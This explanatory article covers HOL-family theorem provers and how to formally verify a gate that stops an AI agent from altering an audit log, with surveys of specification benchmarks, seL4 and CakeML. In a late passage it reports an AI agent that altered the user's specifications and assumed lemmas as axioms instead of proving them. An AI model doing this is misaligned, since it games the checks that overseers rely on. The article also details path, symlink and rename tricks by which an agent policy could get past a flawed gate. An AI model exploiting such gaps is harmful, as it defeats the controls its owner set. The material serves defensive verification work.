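# Higher-order logic theorem provers and AI agent code: what machine-checked proofs can guarantee

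## What a proof assistant is and what it means to prove a program correct

A proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover, is software that people or AI systems use to build formal proofs, and it checks each step. Mathematicians use proof assistants when an argument is too long for referees to vouch for, and engineers use them to verify software and hardware. To prove a program correct, an engineer writes a specification, which states in a formal logic what the program must do, and then proves that the program meets it on every input.

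The code of an AI agent is one candidate for proof. An agent is software that repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out and observes the result. The part that chooses is called the policy. It may be a large language model, whose choices nobody can list in advance. But engineers can put a gate between the policy and the machine, which is a small program that checks each proposed action before it runs. Suppose the gate refuses any write to the path "audit.log", a file of past records that the agent may read but must not alter. The machine's owner wants to know that the log never changes, whatever the policy does. Call this the log example. The gate might be only ten lines long, which is easily short enough to prove correct even if the policy is beyond proof.

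### Testing, automatic checking and proof

Testing can increase confidence in the gate, but it can't cover an unlimited set of inputs. Even if a tester feeds the gate ten thousand proposed actions and confirms that it refuses the ones it should, the policy may propose an action that wasn't tested. Tests are still useful because they take little effort, find many bugs, and run on the actual machine, which a proof never does.

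Automatic checkers can cover all inputs at once, but only for restricted kinds of question. A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and works out whether any assignment makes it true, and an SMT solver adds arithmetic and other theories. *HOL Light Tutorial* (Harrison and Lee, 2025) shows the limits of two tools of this sort in the proof assistant HOL Light. One command proves any formula whose truth depends only on how "and", "or" and "not" combine its parts. It cannot prove that a whole number above 0 and below 7 lies between 1 and 6, because it treats "0 < x" as an opaque unit. A second command, which handles arithmetic, proves the same formula immediately but fails on Fermat's Last Theorem.

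Better tools can automate more proofs, but there will always be a limit. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proved that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it is provable. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (zoep, 2026) recounts this history.

Machine-checked proof separates finding a proof from checking it. Finding a proof may take insight, luck or months of work, but the checker only has to compare each step with a short list of permitted rules. In practice, the user breaks a problem into pieces until each is simple enough for an automatic tool inside the proof assistant to prove.

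### Higher-order logic

The checker needs a logic, and the main systems in this subject use higher-order logic, or HOL. Every expression in HOL has a type. The number 1 has type *num*, a truth value has type *bool*, and a function from numbers to truth values has type *num → bool*. A formula is an expression of type *bool*. Types catch meaningless expressions early. For example, HOL Light rejects "(x < y) + 2" because "x < y" is a truth value, and 2 can't be added to a truth value.

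Higher-order logic has only four kinds of expression: variables, constants, applications of a function to an argument, and abstractions, which build functions. For example, λx. x + 1 is the function that takes x to x + 1. All other notation, including "for all", is shorthand for combinations of these.

What makes the logic higher-order is that variables can stand for functions and for properties, and "for all" can range over them. In first-order logic, the more familiar kind, "for all" ranges only over individual things such as numbers. The principle of induction shows the difference:

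∀P. P 0 ∧ (∀n. P n ⇒ P (n + 1)) ⇒ (∀n. P n)

Higher-order logic can express the principle of induction in a single formula: for every property P of the natural numbers, if 0 has P, and if n + 1 has P whenever n does, then every natural number has P. First-order logic needs a separate axiom for each property.

For agents this matters quite directly, since one can treat a policy as a function from what the agent has seen so far to its next action. Write *run policy n* for the state of the machine after n steps under a given policy. The log theorem then becomes:

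∀policy. ∀n. log (run policy n) = log (run policy 0)

For every policy and every number of steps, the log after those steps equals the log at the start. The proof assumes nothing about how the policy works. It uses induction on n, where P n is the statement that the log after n steps equals the original log. Most of the proof consists of showing that a single step through the gate does not change the log.

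Mike Gordon, who built the first HOL system at Cambridge, adopted this logic for a similar reason. He was verifying hardware, and he modeled a signal on a wire as a function from time to values and a device as a relation between such functions. As he explains in *From LCF to HOL*, this meant he needed to quantify over functions from the start.

### Why a faulty tactic cannot prove a falsehood

A proof assistant is itself a large program, and large programs have bugs. The defence against them goes back to Robin Milner, who in 1972 built a proof checker at Stanford called LCF, for "Logic for Computable Functions". It kept whole proofs in memory and ran out of room, and users could not add their own proof commands. Milner moved to Edinburgh around 1973 and set out to fix both problems. To save memory, the new system would perform every step of a proof but keep only the result. Gordon compares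 this to a lecturer with a small blackboard, who rubs out the early steps of a proof to make space for later ones.

With the proof gone, someone could type in a falsehood and label it a theorem. Milner prevented this by making theorems an abstract type, a kind of data that the rest of a program can create only by calling a fixed set of functions. He called the type *thm*, and the functions that create its values are the axioms and inference rules of the logic. He and his colleagues designed a programming language, ML, whose type checker enforces the restriction, so every value of type *thm* must have come from these functions. The code that implements them is the kernel.

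HOL Light has an extremely small kernel. Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* gives its size as about 400 lines of OCaml, a descendant of ML. His later *HOL Light from the foundations* (2023) gives 430 lines, which implement ten inference rules, three axioms and two principles for introducing definitions. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) reports that the whole distribution came to 84 megabytes in 2019. Most of what a user works with is therefore outside the kernel, the only part that can create a theorem.

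Three of the ten rules are enough to show how the kernel works. The sign ⊢ marks a theorem, with any assumptions to its left.

- REFL takes any expression t and returns ⊢ t = t.
- MK_COMB takes ⊢ f = g and ⊢ a = b and returns ⊢ f a = g b.
- EQ_MP takes ⊢ p = q and ⊢ p and returns ⊢ q.

Suppose the kernel has already produced the theorems ⊢ log2 = log1 (the second step didn't change the log) and ⊢ log1 = log0 (the first step didn't change it either). The user wants to derive the theorem ⊢ log2 = log0.

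```
1.  ⊢ (=) log2 = (=) log2                 REFL
2.  ⊢ (log2 = log1) = (log2 = log0)       MK_COMB on line 1 and ⊢ log1 = log0
3.  ⊢ log2 = log0                         EQ_MP on line 2 and ⊢ log2 = log1
```

The expression "(=) log2" is the equality sign with only one of its two arguments filled in, so it is the function that tests whether its argument equals log2. Line 1 sets that function equal to itself. Line 2 applies it to log1 on one side and log0 on the other; since those are equal, so are the results. The left half of line 2 is already a theorem, so the right half follows in line 3. HOL Light has a primitive rule, TRANS, that does all this in one step. Hurd (2011), in *necessity of the primitive inference rules*, points out that TRANS is redundant and that the closely related OpenTheory kernel leaves it out.

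In practice, people don't write proofs at this level. They use tactics, which are programs that work backwards from a goal. A tactic takes the statement to prove and returns a list of smaller statements that supposedly suffice to prove it, together with a function that is meant to turn theorems for the smaller statements into a theorem for the original one. Tactics are outside the kernel, and as Harrison and Lee stress, ordinary users can write their own.

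Suppose a tactic is wrong. Applied to the goal that the log survives any number of steps, it returns the single subgoal that the log survives the first step. The user proves that easily. The tactic's second half must then build the general theorem from this one using only the kernel's rules, and no sequence of those rules can do it. The tactic stops with an error or returns some other, true theorem that the user did not ask for. The bug wastes the user's time but does not produce a false theorem. This holds whoever wrote the tactic, which is a large part of why the design suits proofs written by machines. The drawback, as Paulson and colleagues note, is that proof procedures become harder to write.

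Users can still undermine this protection, because Gordon's system lets them declare new axioms, and from a false axiom the kernel will correctly derive false theorems. Users of the HOL family therefore customarily define new notions in terms of old ones instead of adding axioms. In HOL Light, Harrison and his co-developers define even "true" this way, as the statement that the function λp. p equals itself. The kernel may also contain bugs, and researchers have since used proof assistants to prove kernels of this kind sound.

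### The HOL family, and how Lean and Rocq differ

Gordon moved to Cambridge in 1981. His colleague Lawrence Paulson was working with Gérard Huet in France on Cambridge LCF, a faster version of Milner's system, and Gordon first added his own notation for describing circuits to it. A visiting researcher then showed him that ordinary predicate logic could express the same thing. Gordon replaced the rules behind the theorem type with those of higher-order logic, kept most of the surrounding code, and had the HOL system running by 1986. A stable release, HOL88, followed.

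HOL4 is its direct descendant, through a rewrite that Konrad Slind began in Calgary at the end of the 1980s. Researchers have used it heavily for work on processors and compilers. *Introduction to HOL* (Myreen, 2024) describes two examples: a detailed model of how ARM processors execute machine code, and CakeML, a compiler for a version of ML that has been proved correct down to the machine code.

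HOL Light began in 1994, when Slind reduced the logical core of HOL to a few hundred lines and John Harrison built a new system around it. Thomas Hales's team used it for most of their formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls. Amazon Web Services uses it to verify machine code that performs cryptographic arithmetic.

Paulson designed Isabelle as a generic prover into which users could load any logic they liked, and his first was a constructive type theory. Higher-order logic became by far the most important, and the combination is called Isabelle/HOL. The best-known Isabelle/HOL proof is that of seL4, an operating system kernel (an unrelated use of the word "kernel"). According to Myreen, Apple and Amazon Web Services independently chose Isabelle/HOL for projects on low-level code. The systems remain closely related, and their developers borrow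 freely from one another. For example, the release notes for HOL4 (2025) list several proof procedures that came from HOL Light.

Much of the recent evidence on AI-written proofs comes from two other proof assistants, Lean and Rocq (called Coq until recently). Rocq is related to HOL through Cambridge LCF, on which Huet ran early experiments with Rocq's logic (Paulson 2022, *Memories*). Lean and Rocq are based on dependent types, which can mention particular values. In Lean, a user can define a type "action permitted in state s" for each state s, and a gate whose output has that type cannot return a forbidden action. HOL has no such types, so the user defines a gate that returns a plain action and proves separately that the action is permitted. Lean and Rocq also treat a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type, so checking the proof means checking the type. They keep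 the expression, and an independent program can check it again. HOL normally keeps only a theorem's statement, though HOL Light users can turn on a recorder that writes the proof steps to a file. For a theorem about something like the gate, the choice between the two traditions is mostly a matter of convenience. People have used both for large software proofs, including those of seL4 in Isabelle/HOL and CompCert, a C compiler, in Rocq.

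### The form of a program theorem

Theorems about programs nearly always have the same shape. Under these assumptions, for all inputs, this program meets this specification.

Myreen's lecture includes a correctness proof for a toy compiler. The compiler takes expressions made of numbers, variables and plus signs and produces instructions for an imaginary machine with numbered registers. The command *compile x k* produces code that should leave the value of expression x in register k, using the registers above k as scratch space. Variables have numbers for names, and variable 0 is stored in register 0. The theorem covers every expression x that evaluates to some result, provided that each variable's register holds the right value at the start and k is larger than every variable's number. Under these conditions, after the code has run, register k contains the result and every register below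 k is unchanged. The main proof in HOL4 is six lines of tactics.

The theorem needs the second assumption. Suppose the compiler is given the expression 2 + v with k = 0, where v is variable 0 and holds 7. The first instruction puts 2 into register 0, overwriting the 7. The next copies the 2 from register 0 into register 1. The last adds the two registers and leaves 4, but the correct answer is 9. With k = 1, the compiled code gives 9. The theorem is true in both cases because it doesn't cover k = 0. If someone calls the compiler with k = 0 and cites the theorem to show that the result is correct, no proof assistant will catch the mistake.

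Assumptions can also contradict each other, and then the theorem is worthless because any statement follows from a contradiction. Harrison and Lee give the example of an inverter, a circuit element whose output is the opposite of its input. If its output is connected to its own input, the logical description of the circuit amounts to "this signal equals its negation". From that, HOL Light proves in one command that the moon is made of cheese. The theorem is valid, but its conclusion depends on a condition that can never hold.

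Most assumptions in serious work are consistent but not exactly true. They describe a machine, a file system or a physical device, and this description, called an environment model, leaves things out on purpose. Gordon's circuit models covered logic but ignored matters such as signal strength, which designers had to handle with other tools. Paulson (2023), in *Mike Gordon and hardware verification*, defends that choice, arguing that a model has to be simple enough to understand and that understanding it includes knowing what it can't do. In the log example, the environment model might assume that every write on the machine passes through the gate. If a backup job writes to the file directly, the log changes even though the theorem is still true.

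The trusted base is everything that must be right for the theorem to hold of the running system but that the theorem does not itself prove. In zoep's account of verified AI-written software, which includes a verified compiler, the user has to trust only the specification and the proof checker. For an agent, the user must also trust the hardware and the environment model, which did not account for the backup job. Harrison concedes that he has no fully satisfactory answer for a sceptic who doubts the programming language, compiler, operating system or processor that the proof assistant runs on. The checker still deserves special attention because, as Kumar, Arthan and colleagues observe in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, it is usually at the centre of the trusted base of every project that uses it, so effort spent on it benefits many projects.

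### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

The trusted base includes the assumption that the logic is consistent, meaning that nobody can derive a contradiction in it. This assumption is hard to remove for a mathematical reason. An inconsistent logic is useless because, in ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every statement. It would therefore be reassuring to prove HOL's consistency within HOL.

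Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a formal system cannot prove its own consistency if its rules can be checked by a machine, it is strong enough for a modest amount of arithmetic, and it is consistent. This is his second incompleteness theorem. HOL easily meets the first two conditions, so a proof in HOL of "HOL is consistent" would show that HOL is inconsistent. An inconsistent system can prove any statement, including that one.

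A stronger logic can prove a weaker one consistent, and Harrison did this for most of HOL Light's logic by adding an axiom that supplies a larger universe of sets. But the stronger logic then needs its own justification, so at some point a person has to accept a logic on other grounds, such as long use or a convincing informal account of what its formulas mean. For a proof about a ten-line gate, this is a very small assumption, far smaller than trusting the file system. The limit matters in practice when an agent must itself decide, by proof, whether to rely on a successor that reasons in the same logic. Löb's theorem, a close relative of Gödel's result, is an obstacle to such a proof.

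## Writing down what the agent code must do

A wrong specification could easily lead to the loss of an audit log, while an inconsistency in HOL is very unlikely to. A proof assistant can confirm that a gate meets its specification, but not that the specification matches what the machine's owner intended, because it has no access to that intent. Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IronSpec*, conclude that nobody can ever prove a specification correct, and Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, points out that the user is the only authority on whether it is. The first task is therefore to write the specification, and people have to check it by means other than proof.

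### The log example in full

Before stating that the log never changes, an engineer has to describe the machine. In the simplest description, a state is a function from path strings to file contents. If s is a state, then s "audit.log" is the current text of the log. The agent can make two kinds of request, Read p and Write p c, where p is a path and c is the new contents. A policy is any function from states to requests. The gate and the effects of each request are as follows:

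```
allowed (Read p)     = true
allowed (Write p c)  = (p ≠ "audit.log")

exec s (Read p)      = s
exec s (Write p c)   = s, except that p now has contents c

step policy s        = if allowed (policy s) then exec s (policy s) else s

run policy s 0       = s
run policy s (n + 1) = step policy (run policy s n)
```

The theorem is then:

∀policy s n. run policy s n "audit.log" = s "audit.log"

This is the earlier log theorem, stated for every start state s. The policy takes the whole state as input, so the theorem covers even a policy that uses everything on the disk. A real language model's output also depends on earlier steps and on random sampling, which a function of the current state can't represent. This hardly matters here, because no request that passes the gate can change the log, however the request was produced.

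The theorem is correctly proved, but its model treats every string as a separate file. Suppose the policy requests Write "./audit.log" with empty contents. The gate allows the request because "./audit.log" and "audit.log" are different strings. In the model, the write changes only what is stored under "./audit.log". On Linux, however, "." means the current directory, so both strings lead to the same file and the write erases the log.

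The gate could strip "./" from the front of each path, but there are many other ways to name a file. The full path from the root directory also leads to the log, and so does "notes/../audit.log" if there is a directory called "notes". A symbolic link, which is a file that points to another path, can have any name. According to the Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*, whether an operation acts on the link or on the file behind it depends on the system call. Debian's *path resolution* page explains that after someone mounts a disk at a path, the path no longer refers to what it did before.

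To repair the model, the engineer splits the state into two functions. The first, *names s*, takes a path to the file it leads to, and the second, *data s*, takes a file to its contents. A write to p now changes the contents of the file *names s p*. In this model the theorem is false for the old gate, and an engineer who tries to prove it will get stuck on the case where a second path leads to the log. The new gate compares files instead of strings:

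allowed s (Write p c) = (names s p ≠ names s "audit.log")

With this gate, the engineer can prove that the log's file keeps its contents:

∀policy s n. data (run policy s n) (names s "audit.log") = data s (names s "audit.log")

The repair introduces a new assumption that the file the gate finds when it looks up a path is the same file the operating system will then write to. This assumption fails if another program redirects a symbolic link between the lookup and the write. The gate can avoid that particular problem by first opening the file without emptying it, then checking which file it has opened, and writing to that open file.

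*A Formal Proof of a Unix Path Resolution Algorithm* specifies path lookup and presents an algorithm that provably meets the specification and always finishes, even though symbolic links can form loops. But the owner's machine may run a different algorithm. Ridge, Sheets and colleagues report in *SibylFS* that real file systems differ in many details from each other and from the written POSIX standard, so someone still has to check the assumption about path lookup on the owner's machine.

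### How specifications go wrong

The path failure came from an environment model that was too simple. The log example can go wrong in at least four other ways.

One is a vacuous assumption, which no state can satisfy. Suppose the engineer keeps the old gate and tries to assume instead that no other path leads to the log:

(∀p. names s p ≠ names s "audit.log") ⇒ (the log never changes)

"For all p" includes "audit.log" itself, so the assumption requires the log's file to differ from itself. As with Harrison and Lee's inverter, any conclusion now follows, including that the log changes at every step. The engineer should have written "p ≠ "audit.log" ⇒" before the inequality. Goldweber and colleagues cite a similar mistake in a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) that its developers had verified and deployed. Part of its specification was vacuous, and in January 2022 the company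 behind it found that the contract allowed double spending.

If the engineer leaves the assumption out altogether, the specification has a missing precondition. For the old gate, this formula is false:

∀policy s n. data (run policy s n) (names s "audit.log") = data s (names s "audit.log")

The specification covers start states in which "./audit.log" also leads to the log. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. If the specification omits the requirement that the list is sorted, binary search can't meet it. This kind of error is the least dangerous because the proof can't succeed, though the engineer may lose days looking for a bug in the program.

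A property can also be too weak:

∀policy s n. length (log after n steps) = length (log at the start)

A policy could replace every character of the log without violating this. Less obviously, the original log theorem is also too weak if it is the whole specification, since a gate that refuses every request satisfies it. The owner presumably wants the agent to get some work done, so the specification needs a second part:

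∀s p c. names s p ≠ names s "audit.log" ⇒ allowed s (Write p c)

Goldweber and colleagues found the same gap in daisy-nfsd, a verified file server whose specification allowed an implementation that always returns an error. Lahiri describes a specification for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required the result to contain only elements that are in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it. Replacing one "implies" with "if and only if" fixed the specification.

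The last kind of error is to leave out an operation. The model has only Read and Write, but a real agent may also be able to rename files:

names (exec s (Rename "notes.txt" "audit.log")) "audit.log" = names s "notes.txt"

After this request, anyone who opens "audit.log" sees the agent's notes. The theorem still holds, but only for a machine that can't rename files. An engineer who adds Rename to the model must also reword the property, because this request doesn't change the old file's contents, only which file the name refers to. Specialists make such omissions too. Several earlier verification projects overlooked asynchronous writes, where data waits in memory before it reaches the disk. *Bilby File System* (Armani and Murray, 2015), which specifies a Linux file system in higher-order logic, includes them.

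All of these errors concern a property that is unusually easy to write down. People disagree about whether anyone could write a comparable formula for "the agent is safe".

### How well AI agents write specifications

If AI agents write the code and the proofs, people will be tempted to let them write the specifications too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tests this by auditing CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems in Lean. Each problem has an English description and a reference specification written by a person. The AI system writes a specification from the description and proves it equivalent to the reference. It then writes a program and proves that it meets the reference. In the original evaluation, no system completed all these steps for more than one problem.

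Sosso and colleagues ran three agents on the benchmark and told them to report any step they believed was impossible and explain why. By CLEVER's own scoring, the best agent completed 59 problems. But the agents kept reporting that reference specifications were wrong, and the audit found flaws in 80 of the 161. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings. Four problems were impossible for other reasons. One required a proof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem in number theory. Another asked for a root of a polynomial as a fraction but lacked the precondition that such a root exists. The only real root of x³ + 2, for example, is not a fraction.

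Sosso and colleagues therefore also scored the agents in ways that don't penalise them for these flaws:

| Agent | Valid specification (161 problems) | Program proved against a sound reference (78 problems) | Whole task, using the agent's own valid specification (157 problems) | Whole task by CLEVER's scoring (161 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 89.7% | 96.2% | 59 |
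| Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 | 93.2% | 92.3% | 90.4% | 56 |
| OpenHands with Kimi K2.5 | 87.0% | 67.9% | 75.2% | 35 |

The high figures for specifications call for some caution, because a problem counts as solved if any of two or three runs succeeded, and the agents themselves mostly judged whether a specification was valid. The researchers inspected Claude's output, but the CLEVER team confirmed only the flaws in the benchmark, not the quality of the new specifications.

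Agarwal and colleagues set a harder test. They had models write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, using Verus, a verifier for Rust. They checked each specification against hidden tests, including inputs that contestants had designed to break one another's programs. Claude Opus 4.6's specifications passed every test on only 51.1% of the problems, and those of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 77.8%. The harder problems and a budget of $2.50 per problem must account for part of the gap between 51.1% and 98.8%. Still, a model's approval of its own specification is weak evidence that the specification is correct. When asked to judge specifications it had written, GPT-5.3-Codex approved 49 of 191 that had failed the tests.

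A model that can write a correct program may still fail to specify what the program must do. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification, and found that the model could solve 153 of them in Python.

Judging by CLEVER's references, people are no more reliable. In 48 of the 80 flawed references, the author misused Lean's notation. The most common mistake, in 15 problems, was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q". For example, one specification should have required the correct remainder whenever the divisor p is positive. Instead, it required p to be positive and the remainder to be correct, which no program can achieve when p = 0. Twelve references had the wrong meaning because they lacked parentheses. A few relied on subtraction of natural numbers, where 3 − 5 is 0 in both Lean and HOL. Another 21 misstated the problem itself.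 In one, the specification for an encryption routine described decryption, and another required the smallest prime in a list instead of the largest.

Proofs often failed to reveal these flaws. The audit counted 81 problems with a flawed reference or helper definition, and for 34 of them Claude wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty specification. It did so for 13 of the 17 problems where the flaw weakened the specification, but for only 21 of the other 64. This makes sense, since a weaker specification is easier to meet.

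### Testing a specification

An engineer can test a specification by proving some of its consequences. The log specification should imply that the gate blocks a write to "audit.log" and allows a write to an unrelated file. Goldweber and colleagues recommend small proofs like these about specific values. One of their examples is a sorting specification that requires the output to be in ascending order but not to contain the same numbers as the input. They try to prove that the specification rejects [42, 500] as the sorted version of [42, 1, 500]. When this fails, they prove that it accepts this wrong answer, which confirms the error.

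The same method uncovered three errors in the specification of QBFT, a verified protocol that computers use to agree on the contents of a blockchain. The model of the attacker wrongly stopped attackers from forwarding some signed data they had received, and it also let them use signatures they had never received. These two errors masked each other, so the safety proof succeeded. When the researchers fixed only the first, they could construct an attack that violated the safety property. For an agent, the policy takes the place of the attacker, and a model that allows it too few kinds of request has the first error.

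Engineers can also try to refute a specification, ideally before anyone writes a program. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin et al., 2026) describes a tool that does this with random tests. For each test input with a known correct answer, the tool searches for a different answer that the specification also accepts. One draft specification, for a program that decides whether a list is a rotated sorted list, required only that the list have this property if the program returns "true". The tool found that the specification also accepted "false" for the list [1, 2, 3], so a program that always returns "false" would have passed.

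Random testing takes little effort but misses many defects. Feng and colleagues used it to find defects in about 10% of the reference specifications in CLEVER and a similar benchmark. According to Sosso and colleagues, that method flagged 18 CLEVER problems, 16 of them because the specification was too weak. The agents' audit found 80.

When a program already has a proof, Goldweber and colleagues make a small change to the specification, such as replacing "≤" with "<", and discard any change that merely weakens it. They then run the proof again. If it still succeeds, the program does something that the original specification didn't require, and a person should decide whether the specification should require it. This is how they found the gap in the file server's specification. Across all their tests, the proof still succeeded after 61 changes, and they considered only 13 of these to be false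 alarms.

None of these methods would have caught the "./audit.log" failure in the original model, because in that model a write to "./audit.log" does not change the log. To find it, the engineer has to give the specification and the real system the same requests and compare the results. Any test that writes to the log through a second path will show the difference. Ridge and colleagues designed their file-system model for this kind of comparison, so it can be used to check whether a real file system's recorded behaviour was allowed. Kim (2026), in a keynote at a programming-languages conference, also recommends both proving a property and testing it on the real system.

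The tests should include behaviour that the specification ought to reject. Agarwal and colleagues turned specifications into Rust programs they could run. GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted everything they should have on 77% of problems, but they also rejected every invalid input and wrong output on only 58%.

Finally, two people or AI systems can each write a specification from the same description and try to prove the two equivalent. In the CLEVER audit, GPT-5.4 identified 72 of the 81 flawed problems by comparing specifications this way, but only 41 by trying to prove programs correct. A mismatch can also show that the description is ambiguous, which only the owner can resolve. For 13 problems, the agents' specifications and the reference reflected different but defensible readings, such as whether a filtered list must keep its original order.

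Agreement between an agent's specification and the reference is less informative than disagreement, because both can be wrong. Three of the agents' specifications passed the comparison because they contained the same error as the reference. In two other cases, the specifications were provably equivalent only because no program could meet either one.

Once the owner is satisfied with the specification, it must not change while the agent works on the proof. In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) describes building a small SAT solver by writing only the specifications and leaving nearly all the code and proofs to an agent. He got one 50-line condition wrong at first and had to revise it. The agent sometimes altered his specifications or assumed lemmas as axioms instead of proving them. Such changes are easy to miss among thousands of lines of proof, so Spiwack advises keeping the statements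 that matter separate from the proofs, where any change to them is easy to notice. In the log example, those statements fit in a file of about a dozen lines, which the owner can reread whenever the agent reports that it has finished.

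## Proving the code correct, from specification to machine code

Once the owner has settled on a specification, the engineer has to prove the log theorem. The proof is by induction on the number of steps, and the only tricky part is choosing what to prove. In the repaired model, *names s* maps a path to a file and *data s* maps a file to its contents. The induction hypothesis has to be stronger than the natural choice, which is that the log's file still has its original contents. The gate blocks writes to whichever file "audit.log" leads to at the time of the write, so if the name led to a different file after the first n steps, the gate would protect that file and the policy could overwrite the original log.

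The engineer therefore proves two things together: after n steps the log's file has its original contents, and every path leads to the same file as at the start. Both are true at step 0, because nothing has happened yet. If both are true after n steps, there are three cases for the policy's next request:

- It asks to read. The state doesn't change.
- It asks to write to a path that leads to the log. The gate refuses, so the state doesn't change.
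- It asks to write to some other path. The write changes the contents of one file, which isn't the log, and it changes no names.

Engineers call a property that survives every step an invariant. In HOL4, the proof looks roughly like this:

```
Theorem step_log:
  ∀policy s.
    names (step policy s) = names s ∧
    data (step policy s) (names s "audit.log") = data s (names s "audit.log")
Proof
  rw [step_def] \\ Cases_on ‘policy s’ \\ fs [allowed_def, exec_def]
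QED

Theorem run_log:
  ∀n policy s.
    names (run policy s n) = names s ∧
    data (run policy s n) (names s "audit.log") = data s (names s "audit.log")
Proof
  Induct \\ rw [run_def] \\ metis_tac [step_log]
QED
```

The first theorem covers a single step. Its tactics expand the definition of *step*, split on whether the policy's request is a read or a write, and simplify each case using the definitions of the gate and the requests. The second theorem covers any number of steps. *Induct* sets up the induction, and *metis_tac* searches for a proof from the one-step theorem and the induction hypothesis.

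The HOL4 theorem is about *step*, which is a mathematical function, but the owner's machine runs machine code. People have often closed this gap by having the proof assistant print such a function as ML or Haskell source code and trusting that the program means the same thing. *Proof-producing translation of higher-order logic into pure and stateful ML* (Myreen and Owens, 2014) quotes Harrison's description of this as "a glaring leap of faith". Several methods can now replace this trust with a proof.

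### seL4: from a specification to C

An operating system kernel such as seL4 has full control of the hardware. seL4 is a microkernel, so it provides only a few basic mechanisms, such as memory protection and messages between programs. Drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. A program can use an object only if it holds a capability, a token that grants access to that particular object.

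The log theorem assumes that every write passes through the gate, and capabilities could enforce this. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, describes a design in which untrusted programs can communicate with one another only through a trusted one. If the gate is the trusted program and nothing else has a capability that gives access to the disk, neither the agent nor a stray backup job can write to the log directly.

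In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described the kernel in Isabelle/HOL at three levels of detail and proved that each level refines the one above it, meaning that the upper level allows everything the lower level can do. The scheduler, which chooses the next thread (a strand of execution in a program) to run, shows how the levels differ. The abstract specification allows the scheduler to pick any thread that is ready to run, or to idle. In the executable specification, which a tool generates from a Haskell prototype, the scheduler searches a set of queues from highest priority to lowest. The C code implements those queues with arrays and pointers.

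To prove refinement, the team first defined a relation R between abstract and concrete states. R σ s means that the concrete state s is a correct representation of the abstract state σ. They then proved a condition of this form, which computer scientists call forward simulation:

∀σ s s′. R σ s ∧ concrete s s′ ⇒ ∃σ′. abstract σ σ′ ∧ R σ′ s′

Here *concrete s s′* means that the detailed program can go from s to s′ in one step, and *abstract σ σ′* means the same for the specification. For every step the program can take, the specification must have a matching step that leaves the two states related again. Suppose threads A and B are both ready and A has the higher priority. The executable specification picks A. The abstract specification allows A, B or neither, so it has a matching step. If a bug made the program pick a thread that was still waiting for a message, there would be no matching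 step and the proof would fail.

The condition is useful only if R is true to begin with. The boot code has to make R true, but the proof does not cover that code.

Klein and colleagues proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code refines the abstract specification. The model represents user programs as arbitrary changes to whatever memory they can access, so the theorem covers malicious programs. It also implies that the kernel never crashes and that every call to it returns.

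Any property of the form "if this is true before a kernel call, that is true after it" carries over from the abstract specification to the C code. Confidentiality is harder to carry over, because a scheduler that used a secret to choose between threads A and B would still satisfy the refinement condition but would leak the secret to anyone who could see which thread ran.

Before verification, student projects and a port to another processor had turned up 16 defects in the C code. Klein and colleagues found another 144 during the proof, most of them simple mistakes. For example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active, but one piece of code compared the result with NULL.

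### From C to the binary

The 2009 proof stopped at the C code, so a compiler bug could still have introduced errors into the running kernel. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, Sewell, Myreen and Klein removed most of this risk by checking the compiler's output, a method called translation validation. This let them use gcc unchanged, without proving anything about it in general. They proved that the compiled binary of the kernel, which by then had 9,500 lines of C, refines the C code as formalized in Isabelle/HOL.

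To compare the two, they had to turn the binary into something readable. A tool in HOL4 called a decompiler takes machine code and produces a logical function, together with a theorem that the function correctly describes what the code does. Myreen gives an example in which five ARM instructions become, in slightly condensed form:

```
f (r0, r1, m) = g (0, r1, m)
g (r0, r1, m) = if r1 = 0 then (r0, r1, m)
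                else g (r0 + 1, m r1, m)
```

Here r0 and r1 are registers, and m is the memory. The function starts at the address in r1, follows a chain of addresses through memory until it reaches 0, and counts the links. The five instructions therefore compute the length of a linked list, which is hard to see from the machine code. For seL4, Sewell and colleagues converted both the decompiled functions and the C code into flow graphs and used two SMT solvers to prove that they matched.

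This worked for all the previously verified functions at gcc's first optimisation level. At the second level, which seL4 normally used, it worked for most functions without loops. Staying at the first level made system calls 15–20% slower.

Sewell and colleagues tried compiling seL4 with CompCert, a verified compiler, but CompCert's proof is in Rocq and uses its own formal description of C. That description might disagree with the one in Isabelle/HOL, especially where kernel code deliberately breaks the C standard to control hardware. Colias Group (2025) adds that CompCert's output runs slower than gcc's.

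### CakeML: generating the code from the logic

The CakeML project starts from functions in HOL4 and generates the program from them. Myreen and Owens built the first part, a translator from logical functions into ML. Given this definition of a function that sums a list,

```
sum = foldl (λx y. x + y) 0
```

it produces this program:

```
val sum = foldl (fn x => fn y => x+y) 0
```

The two look alike but are different kinds of thing. The first is a mathematical function, which has a value for every list. The second is a text that a machine evaluates step by step, and such a text could in principle loop forever or stop with an error. For each function it translates, the tool therefore also proves a certificate theorem, roughly of this form:

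Eval env ⌊sum⌋ ((list num → num) sum)

Here ⌊sum⌋ is the program text and the last *sum* is the logical function. The theorem guarantees that the program, when run on an ML list that represents a list of numbers, will finish and return the ML number that represents their sum. Myreen and Owens do the same with quicksort. A proof shows that the logical function returns its input in sorted order. Combined with the certificate, this shows that the ML program always finishes and returns its input in sorted order.

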